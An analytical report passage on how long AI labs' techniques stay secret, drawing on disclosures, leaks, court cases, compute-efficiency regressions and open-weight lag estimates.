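Google DeepMind announced **AlphaEvolve** in May 2025. The system keeps a collection of programs that attempt a task. A language model writes altered versions of the better ones, an automatic test scores them, and the cycle repeats. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, chip design and faster matrix multiplication among its uses. According to the announcement, Google had already used one of AlphaEvolve's results, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, for more than a year, and the rule recovered an average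 of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

Google had therefore used the system, or an early version of it, since about May 2024 at the latest. The general idea was already public, because many of the same researchers had published a paper on the same principle in *Nature* in January 2024, which is cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). Google kept a more capable version and its results secret for at least a year.

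Outsiders built similar systems soon after Google disclosed AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source ones, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which appeared in October 2025 and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Outsiders therefore took about five months to catch up on some tasks, whereas Google had used AlphaEvolve privately for at least a year. The comparison is rough, because results on mathematical benchmarks don't show that the open system would work as well in Google's data centres. Outsiders also don't know whether another company had a similar system in private.

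**Character.AI's serving methods.** In June 2024 Character.AI, a chatbot company, explained how it had cut the cost of serving its models by a factor of 33 since late 2022. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier word in a conversation, which takes a lot of memory. One of the company's methods was to let neighbouring layers of the model share these results. Researchers at MIT had published the same idea a month earlier. Character.AI did not say when it had introduced the method, so its lead could be anywhere from zero to about a year and a half.

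About six weeks after the post, Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, and Character.AI moved away from building its own large models. When it published the post, Character.AI may have had little reason left to guard its methods, or it may have wanted to show recruits and potential partners how efficient it was.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, which let outsiders inspect design choices that the company had not described for its other recent models. One of these choices concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier word. The weights normally have to add up to one, even when no earlier word is relevant. In gpt-oss, a learned number in the calculation lets the total fall below one.

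OpenAI compared this method in its documentation to two ideas that outsiders had published in 2023, so it was not claiming a separate discovery. It did not say when it had first used the method. OpenAI also chose which models to release, and could have left out any design feature it wanted to protect.

**R1's training details.** DeepSeek disclosed its work on R1 in stages. The *Nature* version of its paper, published about eight months after the first version, gave R1's training cost for the first time ($294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model) and clarified what kinds of data the company had used. By then other laboratories were already trying to replicate the method, so withholding these details probably protected little.

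| Technique | First private use | First outside publication | Holder's disclosure | Sign that a rival already had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1's training method | Unknown; before September 2024 | January 2025, after o1's release | September 2024, in outline | Disputed |
| AlphaEvolve | By about May 2024 | Unknown for the full system before its release | May 2025 | Unknown |
| Character.AI's shared storage | Unknown; by June 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 | Unknown, apart from the MIT paper |
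| Attention design in gpt-oss | Unknown; by August 2025 | 2023 | August 2025 | The idea was public |
| R1's data recipe | By January 2025 | Unknown | January to September 2025 | Unknown |

Of the five cases, only AlphaEvolve has even a rough date for early private use, and that date comes from the company. A complete lead time can't be calculated for any of the five, because none has both a known start date and a known date when someone else independently found the technique.

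### What companies leave undisclosed

Companies have the most reason to describe a technique once it has lost its commercial value. Average leads calculated from late disclosures therefore leave out the longest leads, in both AI and cryptography.

OpenAI's preview of o1 doesn't fit this pattern. Its method was still extremely valuable, but the company could not sell the model without showing that the approach worked. Google could profit from AlphaEvolve for a year without revealing it, because the savings came from its own data centres. Late disclosures will therefore include more techniques that are visible in a product than techniques that only make training or serving cheaper. If cost-saving techniques stay secret longer, their underrepresentation will also make leads look shorter than they are.

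The dates are also hard to trust. GCHQ could point to internal reports from the 1970s, but an AI company that says it had a method two years ago usually offers no proof. Seventeenth-century scientists solved this problem with anagrams. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as one in 1676 and revealed the solution two years later. When a company first uses a technique, it could similarly publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a document without revealing the document's contents. Anyone could check the date once the company released the document. Outsiders could also roughly estimate how many secrets the company still held by counting the unexplained fingerprints, provided it did not pad the list with trivial ones.

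## Leaked recipes and court records

AI companies usually describe a technique publicly once they have little to lose by doing so. A leak happens at a time the company did not choose, so it can reveal a technique that is still worth keeping secret. But leaks are a biased sample of secret techniques, because some techniques get out much more easily than others. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, though lawyers choose which documents to request and which to show.

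### Which techniques are likely to leak

A RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes six properties that matter when a company wants to protect a technique. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily others can obtain it, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. The study does not treat leaks as a sample, but its definitions suggest which techniques such a sample would overrepresent.

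| Property | Meaning | Over-represented among leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much one must convey to pass the technique on | Short ideas, such as a prompt format that fits in a few sentences |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | Methods that engineers and support staff all use |
| Medium | Where it exists: code, documents, slides, model weights, memory | Methods that exist in several places at once |
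| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | Methods that change what users see |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models and hardware | General methods, if someone is stealing on purpose |
| Shelf life | How long until others find it or something better replaces it | Long-lived methods |

The secrecy of a technique depends on whichever form of it is easiest to leak. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could repeat from memory, but an employee can copy the files.

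Whether outsiders believe a leak also depends on what they can observe. A model's speed and answers give some clues to its architecture, so people can compare a rumour about the architecture with the product. They can't do this with a rumour about a training trick that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour. Such tricks are therefore under-represented among leaks, and probably even more so among confirmed leaks.

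Techniques with a long shelf life are more likely to leak because they have more time to do so. Suppose every secret technique has a 2% chance of leaking in any month. One that would otherwise stay secret and useful for three years has a 52% chance of leaking in that time, while one that a competitor finds after two months has a 4% chance of leaking first. If a company holds equal numbers of both, about 13 long-lived techniques will leak for every short-lived one. Leaks therefore tend to overstate how long leads last, whereas late disclosures understate it because they leave out the longest leads.

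Companies can also influence what leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect them to use the six properties to decide which techniques to restrict to small groups. In one of the study's examples, a data researcher needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. Under a strict regime, she receives a summary that omits the recipe, so the summary is all she can leak. If companies protect their best techniques this way, most of what leaks will be material they cared less about.

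### Leaks of familiar methods

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its architecture. On 10 July, Patel and Wong published what they said was the design in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was a mixture of experts. In this kind of model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component chooses which experts process each word fragment.

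According to the report, GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and two of them processed each fragment. The experts would have held 1.78 trillion parameters in total, but each fragment would have used only 222 billion, or an eighth. A model built this way is much cheaper to run than its total size suggests.

OpenAI has not publicly confirmed these figures. The Decoder noted that they agreed with most of what the programmer George Hotz and others had already said, but these accounts may share a source.

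Google researchers had already published a mixture-of-experts design for language models in 2017. In December 2021 Google described GLaM, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that sent each fragment of text to two of 64 experts. The news in July 2023 was OpenAI's choice of this known method for its best model and the sizes it had settled on.

Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's design because it was "replicable", and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and at least five other companies to match the model soon. OpenAI gained more from secrecy if "replicable" meant that competitors could quickly copy the design from a paper, but little if it meant that they could easily arrive at it without help. A mixture of experts fits the second meaning better, since Google had already published the main idea.

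Anthropic's largest known leak came at the end of March 2026, when the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that, days earlier, the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model. TechSpot (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed the Claude Code leak and blamed human error in packaging a release.

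The roughly 512,000 lines of code were for the software around the model, known as scaffolding, not the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolding among the techniques worth protecting because it can make a model more capable without retraining. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* singled out how the tool handles memory. The tool's instructions told Claude to treat its earlier notes as a hint and check them against the code before acting. Claude could update its index of notes only after successfully saving a file, so failed attempts did not mislead it later. The code also contained an unreleased mode, KAIROS, that would keep Claude working in the background.

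Competitors had already published much of this kind of material. OpenAI released the code of its command-line programming tool, Codex CLI, in April 2025, and Google did the same with Gemini CLI two months later. The rule about saving first and indexing afterwards resembles one database designers have followed for decades. KAIROS had not been public, but it revealed more about Anthropic's plans than about any method others would have struggled to invent.

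### A leak of something newer

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss recovered a long text from Claude Opus 4.5 that described the model's character, its ethics and how it should think of itself. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text came from a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from example text. She added that the recovered versions were not always accurate but that most were "pretty faithful" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

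This document was closer to a real secret than GPT-4's reported architecture. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* described the approach as apparently unique in the industry, though parts of it had precedents. In 2022, Anthropic had published a method for training a model against a list of written principles, and in December 2024, OpenAI described how it trained reasoning models on the text of its safety rules. A long character description meant to shape a model's whole personality was less familiar.

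The document was also hard to keep secret because it was short compared with a training pipeline, it affected what every user saw, and the model had absorbed much of its wording. The company could restrict access to the file, but its released product could reproduce a good part of the text.

Anthropic probably lost little lead time, since the leak mainly brought forward a planned disclosure. Askell said that the company meant to release the full document, and in January 2026, about seven weeks after her statement, it published a long constitution for Claude. Competitors also learned from her statement that Anthropic had used the document in training, which they could not have confirmed from the text alone.

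### Training data in copyright cases

Lawsuits by authors who accused AI companies of copying their books have revealed other practices. In June 2025 William Alsup, the judge in a case against Anthropic, found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In a similar case against Meta, internal messages showed that staff had downloaded books from LibGen, a large pirate library.

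Alsup ruled that training on the books was lawful but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Meta won a ruling that its training was lawful on the evidence the plaintiffs presented. Neither ruling covers whether using the books gave the companies an advantage.

The practices were embarrassing and costly, but hardly new. Meta had listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its training data in its 2023 paper on the first Llama model. Google had been scanning library books since 2004. The court records showed how much had been copied and confirmed who had done it.

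The authors' lawyers mostly wanted to know where the books came from. A competitor would care more about how a company filters the books and how much weight it gives them in training. Those details matter less to a copyright claim, so copyright cases are a poor guide to how many data techniques a company keeps secret.

### The Google files

The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, comes closer to testing whether the material was secret. Prosecutors said that between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he moved 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, to a personal account. Courthouse News reported that the case focused on 105 of these, which the government said contained trade secrets. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the material covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and software that makes thousands of chips work as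 one supercomputer.

The two sides disagreed about how much of the technology was already public. Ding's lawyer argued that Google's own patents described much of it (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*). The government's expert testified that the technology was extremely valuable to competitors and not publicly available (Miller, 2026, *Google data center technology extremely valuable, not public, US jury told*). A defence expert, Steve Novak, accepted that competitors would value some of the information, but said they could not use the documents to copy Google's data centres (Miller, 2026, reporting the following week).

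On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He left the trade-secret convictions in place and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the US State Department had sanctioned his business network.

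To convict him, the jury had to accept that at least some of the information was not generally known and had economic value because it was secret. The verdict is stronger evidence of that value than a company's own claim. But Amazon and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, and the verdict does not show whether they had privately solved the same problems, so some of Google's secrets could be hidden multiples, which several companies discovered independently and kept secret.

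The 105 documents are about 8% of what Ding took. The true share of valuable documents could be higher, because prosecutors had reason to concentrate on the ones they could defend best in court. The low figure therefore may not mean that even a thief with inside knowledge gets mostly unremarkable material.

The case also casts some doubt on the idea that large techniques are hard to steal. Ding copied thousands of pages without difficulty. If Novak was right, the techniques were protected by how much else a competitor would need in order to use them. Ding was more optimistic, at least in front of investors, though a founder raising money has every reason to make copying sound easy. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, his Chinese company mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

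### xAI's claim against OpenAI

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI employees to obtain source code and other secrets behind xAI's chatbot, Grok. The complaint concerned eight people who had left for OpenAI. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but did not say whether the recruiter had told them to.

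Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026) quotes her as writing, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". She dismissed the amended version with prejudice on 15 June, which means xAI cannot file it again (Konduparty, 2026).

There was no trial. When considering such a dismissal, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. Lin therefore did not decide whether the former employees took anything, and did not need to decide whether the code contained methods that OpenAI lacked. The case proves neither that OpenAI copied xAI nor that xAI had nothing worth copying.

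Her reasoning matters more for estimates of diffusion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her view that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, said xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. A technique can therefore reach a competitor through a new employee without a court establishing that it did.

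Court records contain many bulky files, while leaks to the press are likely to contain many short ideas. An employee who copies a thousand files leaves a log that the company can take to court, but explaining an idea over lunch leaves no such evidence. Companies also ask judges to keep the details of their secrets out of the public record, so outsiders often learn the subject of a secret without learning the technique.

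### What a leak of known methods implies

Apart from the Claude document, the leaks that outsiders can inspect contain mostly familiar methods. This is some evidence that AI companies have few important secrets, but its strength depends on how the material became public.

Suppose a leak exposes 20 of a company's techniques, and outsiders had already published all of them. If the 20 were a random sample of everything the company uses, unpublished techniques would probably make up less than about 14% of the total. If their share were larger, the chance of drawing 20 published techniques would be below 5%.

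A leak full of old techniques is unsurprising if the company protects its new ones moderately better. Suppose that 30% of its techniques are new, and that each of these is a quarter as likely to leak as a familiar one. New techniques would then make up about 10% of what leaks, and a leak of 20 techniques would contain no new ones about one time in eight. If the company guarded everything equally, that would happen less than one time in a thousand.

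Techniques that leak together also tend to be of the same kind. The Claude Code files all came from one product, so even if they contain hundreds of methods, they are much less informative than hundreds of methods sampled independently. The leak is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's programming tool contained few important secrets in March 2026, but almost no evidence about how Anthropic trains its models. Similarly, if the reports were right, GPT-4's architecture was a familiar type, but OpenAI could have combined it with an unpublished way of selecting data.

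### Why a leak ends the test

A leak, like an early disclosure, cuts a lead short, so nobody can observe how long competitors would have needed to find the method on their own. If a company starts using a method in January, the method leaks in July, and a competitor adopts it in October, the case counts as an observation that ended after six months without a rediscovery, rather than a rediscovery after nine months.

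A competitor's researchers can't prove that they never read a leak, so it makes little difference if they didn't. People had copied the Claude Code files more than 40,000 times before Anthropic could remove them, according to *Inside Claude Code*. In December 2023, five months after the reports about GPT-4, the French company Mistral released Mixtral, a model that sends each word fragment to two of eight experts. Mistral could have relied entirely on Google's papers, but it could also have been encouraged by the news that OpenAI's best model worked in much the same way. Mixtral therefore can't count as an independent discovery of OpenAI's design choice.

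Records dated before a leak can still rule it out as a source in some cases. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have public histories of changes to their code, so if either tool had a rule like Claude Code's before the end of March 2026, its developers did not get it from that month's leak. But NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already exposed Claude Code's source code once in 2025, so a matching rule that a competitor added between the two leaks may not be independent.

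## Performance gaps as a trace of unpublished techniques

A secret technique may still affect a product that outsiders can test. If a company's models score higher than other models trained with the same amount of computing power, the company may be doing something its competitors are not. But the gap in scores reflects the combined effect of everything the company does differently, so it does not identify any single technique.

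### Predicting scores from compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies this idea to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard, to which the paper adds some closed models. Its main benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics.

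1. Estimate each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Llama 2 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations.
2. Adjust each score so that random guessing counts as zero, then convert the adjusted score *y* to log-odds, ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where even a large improvement in a model moves its score only slightly.
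3. Fit the equation below to all the models.
4. Convert each effect into a compute factor, 10^(effect / 0.79), which says how many times more compute would have produced the same improvement.

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and takes one value for each of three periods. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", measures how much better a company's models do than those of small developers, after accounting for compute and release date. The remainder is specific to each model.

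### What the study found

Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute. Developers differed widely. The approximate ranges below are calculated from the study's standard errors, treating the 0.79 as exact.

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60 times | 37–99 |
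| xAI | 13 times | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 times | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 times | 0.2–380 |
| Google | 6 times | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 times | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 2 times | 0.6–8 |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to be of much use. OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient. These companies are among those most likely to hold valuable secrets, but they release few models and rarely say how much compute they used.

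Mertens and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores each factor explains. They added the factors to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Compute explains 32% of the variation among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from ten major developers. Developer effects explain 14–18% in these two samples, and up to 34% when the team splits the 122 models by size. Shared progress explains 3–10%, depending on the sample. These three factors leave 32–47% unexplained.

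The study's claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from just two models. Llama 2 70B had the top MMLU-Pro score in the first period, 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last, 84.6%. The study attributes 77% of the first score and 88% of the second to compute. Its coefficients give those percentages if one measures the benefit of compute from a tiny model trained with about 10¹⁸ operations, but starting from 10²² would give 52% and 81%.

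The difference between the two models' scores, 2.5 in log-odds, is a better test because it needs no starting point. According to the study, extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute relatively poorly. Taken at face value, scale alone could have produced the whole improvement.

Techniques mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold. On the MATH Level 5 mathematics benchmark, compute again explained most of the top models' performance (73–75%), although shared progress had a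 larger effect, equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to compute. They also think part of the efficiency gain is proprietary, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

### What a developer effect measures

Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest estimated advantages, but neither company kept its general approach secret. Nvidia explained publicly in 2024 that it made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model, then training the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to imitate the larger one. Microsoft has published papers since 2023 on its Phi series of small models, which learned partly from textbook-like passages written by other language models. Microsoft withheld much of that text, so a competitor who knew the technique could still lack the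 data.

The compute figures also leave out the earlier training that these small models build on. The figure for Minitron 4B covers only the 94 billion tokens of later training. Nvidia had already trained the parent model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations, nearly 300 times the Minitron figure and more than Flan-UL2 used. The 50-fold fall is real for a company that already owns a suitable parent model, but much of it comes from reusing earlier compute.

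A developer effect also includes engineering skill and tuning to benchmarks. A company that trains its models on questions resembling those in MMLU-Pro will seem to have a secret technique, even if its models are no better at anything else.

The study could also understate the effect of a real secret. The small developers in the comparison group probably benefit from the large developers' techniques, because most of the 809 models are adaptations of 211 base models. If a small team fine-tunes Llama, its model inherits the effects of whatever Meta did to train it, including anything Meta never described, which makes Meta's advantage look smaller.

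A temporary lead is also hard to see, because each developer has a single effect for the whole 30 months. Suppose a company released models at a steady rate, and a technique made them ten times as efficient for six of those months, after which everyone had it. The company's average advantage would be only about 1.6 times. The rest would go into the remainder, where it would not stand out. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of the remainder use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, ordinary variation alone would make about one model in 18 look at least ten times as efficient as expected.

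The study also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because its figures do not cover the compute a model uses while answering. It therefore omits the best-known recent example of a technique that a company used before disclosing it. When the ten models were included, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

### Secrets that look like compute or shared progress

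If all the major developers found the same technique and kept it secret, their models would improve together. In a comparison among those developers, the gain would look like shared progress, just as it would if the technique had been published. In the full sample, part of the gain would appear as an advantage over small developers.

If companies use a technique only in their largest training runs, its benefit can appear in the equation as an effect of compute. This matters most at the frontier, where the study finds the smallest role for techniques.

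The study also counts operations, not chips or money. Suppose a company discovers how to keep its chips busy 50% of the time when competitors manage 35%. It can then perform 43% more operations on the same chips in the same time. The regression treats this as a larger training run, not a gain in efficiency, although the technique produced the extra operations.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used in the initial training of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Thirteen of them perform mathematically equivalent calculations more efficiently, for example by dividing the work among thousands of chips. A company that kept all 13 secret would gain a great deal, but its models would score no higher for a given number of operations.

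### Doubtful compute figures

For most large closed models, outsiders can only guess at the number of parameters and tokens. Mertens and colleagues took such estimates for 16 models from one website and acknowledge that they are very uncertain. They put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶, about a tenth as much. Under the study's estimate, extra compute explains more than the entire 2.5-point rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, but if Epoch is right and the study's coefficients stayed the same, it would explain about 2.1 points.

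The team repeated the analysis without the 16 models and again found that compute mattered most. The top model in this second analysis was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, or 1.8 above Llama 2 70B in log-odds. (The study's table gives this difference as 2.5, which is the figure for GPT-4.5.) The team attributed 1.5 to compute.

That result depends on how one counts the compute of a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. The study's figure of 10^25.8 operations matches a calculation with all 671 billion. Epoch's figure, 3.3 × 10²⁴, matches one with 37 billion and is about a nineteenth as large. With Epoch's figure, compute would explain only about 0.5 of the rise, and most of the improvement would have to come from techniques, data or something else. Companies use mixtures of experts to reduce compute, so counting every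 parameter includes the compute they avoided. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's estimated advantage is the smallest of the ten.

The results also change when the analysis includes only large models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. OpenAI appears to be about 31 times as efficient as Meta, compared with about twice as efficient in the full sample. Overestimates of compute for the largest closed models could produce some of this difference, because they make extra compute look less useful than it is. Until companies disclose how much compute they use, this kind of regression can provide little evidence about secrets at the frontier.

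### How far open-weight models trail

Another approach measures the gap in time instead of compute. If the best open-weight models soon match the best closed ones, the closed companies' combined advantage cannot be very large.

In May 2026 Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This rule is generous because an open-weight model with a slightly lower score can count as caught up. If Epoch required a higher score, the lag would be six months.

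The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch warns that this figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus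 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests, and warns against applying either result to abilities other than cyberattacks.

| Source | What it measured | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | Most of 2025 | 6–10 |
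| AISI | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer figures of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs (September 2026) and 6–7 months in cyber abilities (October 2026). The October figure does not clearly contradict AISI's, because the two organisations used different tests and the October comparison involved a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Scores also depend on how the tests are run. Interconnects points out that Epoch's index uses simple, standardised setups, whereas people who program with models usually run them in tools such as Claude Code, which the models were trained with. A model's index score may therefore differ from its performance in practice.

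### A short lag and a long-lived secret

Closed companies' techniques, data and extra chips together put them about four months ahead of open-weight developers, after subtracting anything the open-weight developers do better. This lead does not show how long any one technique stays secret.

Suppose a closed company has a technique that triples the value of its compute, and nobody else finds it for three years. A competitor doubles the value of its compute with a different technique, and gains another factor of 1.5 by training on the closed company's outputs. If the two use equal compute, their models will perform equally well throughout the three years. Outsiders would see no lag, even though nobody had rediscovered the technique.

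Training on a stronger model's outputs can give a developer the benefit of a technique without revealing the technique. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 showed that a small model can learn a great deal from a strong model's worked answers. If competitors rely on this method, they may catch up quickly after each release but still need the closed company to release a better model before they can improve further.

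Open-weight developers may also have techniques that closed companies lack. Epoch AI gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, a slightly higher index score than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 1/86 as much training compute. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. Six months of general progress and learning from other models' outputs could also explain part of the difference. But if the compute gap is anywhere near that large, Kimi K2.5's developer used training compute far more efficiently than xAI did.

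Like the gap between o1 and R1, the lag leaves out any time a closed company spent using a technique privately before releasing a model.

### Benchmarks with a ceiling

The gap between developers on a benchmark can shrink even if no secrets are spreading. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers on a fixed compute budget with developers whose compute spending grows exponentially. Those on the fixed budget still improve, thanks to better hardware and algorithms, but more slowly. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0% to 100%, the gap eventually shrinks to zero because both groups approach that limit.

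When a measure has no ceiling and performance on it grows reasonably smoothly, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Few common measures grow that slowly. For example, the length of task a model can complete has no fixed limit, so the leaders could stay ahead on it permanently.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that both groups have access to the same algorithmic progress. However, their result for measures with an upper limit depends only on both groups' effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better hardware and algorithms) continuing to grow exponentially. The result would still hold if the leaders kept their best techniques secret and their technical lead grew every year.

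Under the equation from Mertens and colleagues, a technique equivalent to ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 95% only to about 98%. Outsiders could easily miss the second improvement, although the technique is equally powerful in both cases. Converting scores to log-odds corrects for this in principle, but near the ceiling a few badly written questions can affect scores more than a real difference between models does.

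### Catalogues of innovations

One might instead list the techniques used in strong models and study how people found them. Barnett went through the technical reports for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on, then estimated how much compute each technique's inventors had used. The research in the original transformer paper needed about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and a single machine with eight chips. About half of the 36 techniques could have been developed with eight or fewer Nvidia H100 chips.

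These figures cover only publicly described techniques, so they are limited evidence that secrecy gains little, even though thousands of groups could afford eight chips. Barnett chose models whose developers had explained in detail how they trained them. He acknowledges that this leaves out innovations inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which often work at the largest scales and whose innovations may need different amounts of compute. If some of those techniques emerge only in very large experiments, the catalogue omits the ones that the fewest competitors could find.

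The catalogue also understates the effort of discovery, because it counts the experiments in the paper that introduced a technique but not earlier failures or, in many cases, later tests that showed the technique worked at scale. Even by this count, the compute used to develop new techniques, excluding those that needed almost none, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, independent discovery will become harder for groups without many chips.

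The catalogue also cannot provide a rediscovery rate, because it records who introduced each technique but not who else found it. Five of the 17 techniques listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, but Barnett notes that developers tend to cite their own work, so even that share may be too high.

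## What firms and AI insiders say about their own secrets

Test scores can suggest that a company knows something its competitors don't, but only people inside the company can say what it is. A survey of firms can cover all their innovations, counting secret methods equally with published ones. But the answers are opinions, and a research manager who knows exactly what the firm is hiding may have little idea what its competitors are.

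### How well managers think secrecy works

Economists have run surveys of this kind in manufacturing since the 1980s. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey of 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business. The questions covered typical experience in each industry rather than in the manager's own firm. Managers were more willing to answer because they didn't have to reveal company practices, but they were partly describing competitors.

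The managers scored ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new production processes, secrecy averaged 4.3, ahead of patents at 3.5 but behind lead time at 5.1. For new products, secrecy averaged 3.6, behind patents at 4.3. Levin and colleagues explain that firms want customers to see a new product, which also lets competitors examine it, but can keep a process inside the factory. By this reasoning, an AI training method should be easier to protect than a feature that users can see.

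Secrecy is one way to get lead time, so lead time's higher score isn't evidence that secrecy is ineffective. For processes, ratings of the two tended to rise and fall together. A score of 4.3 also can't be converted into months, and managers in the same industry often disagreed.

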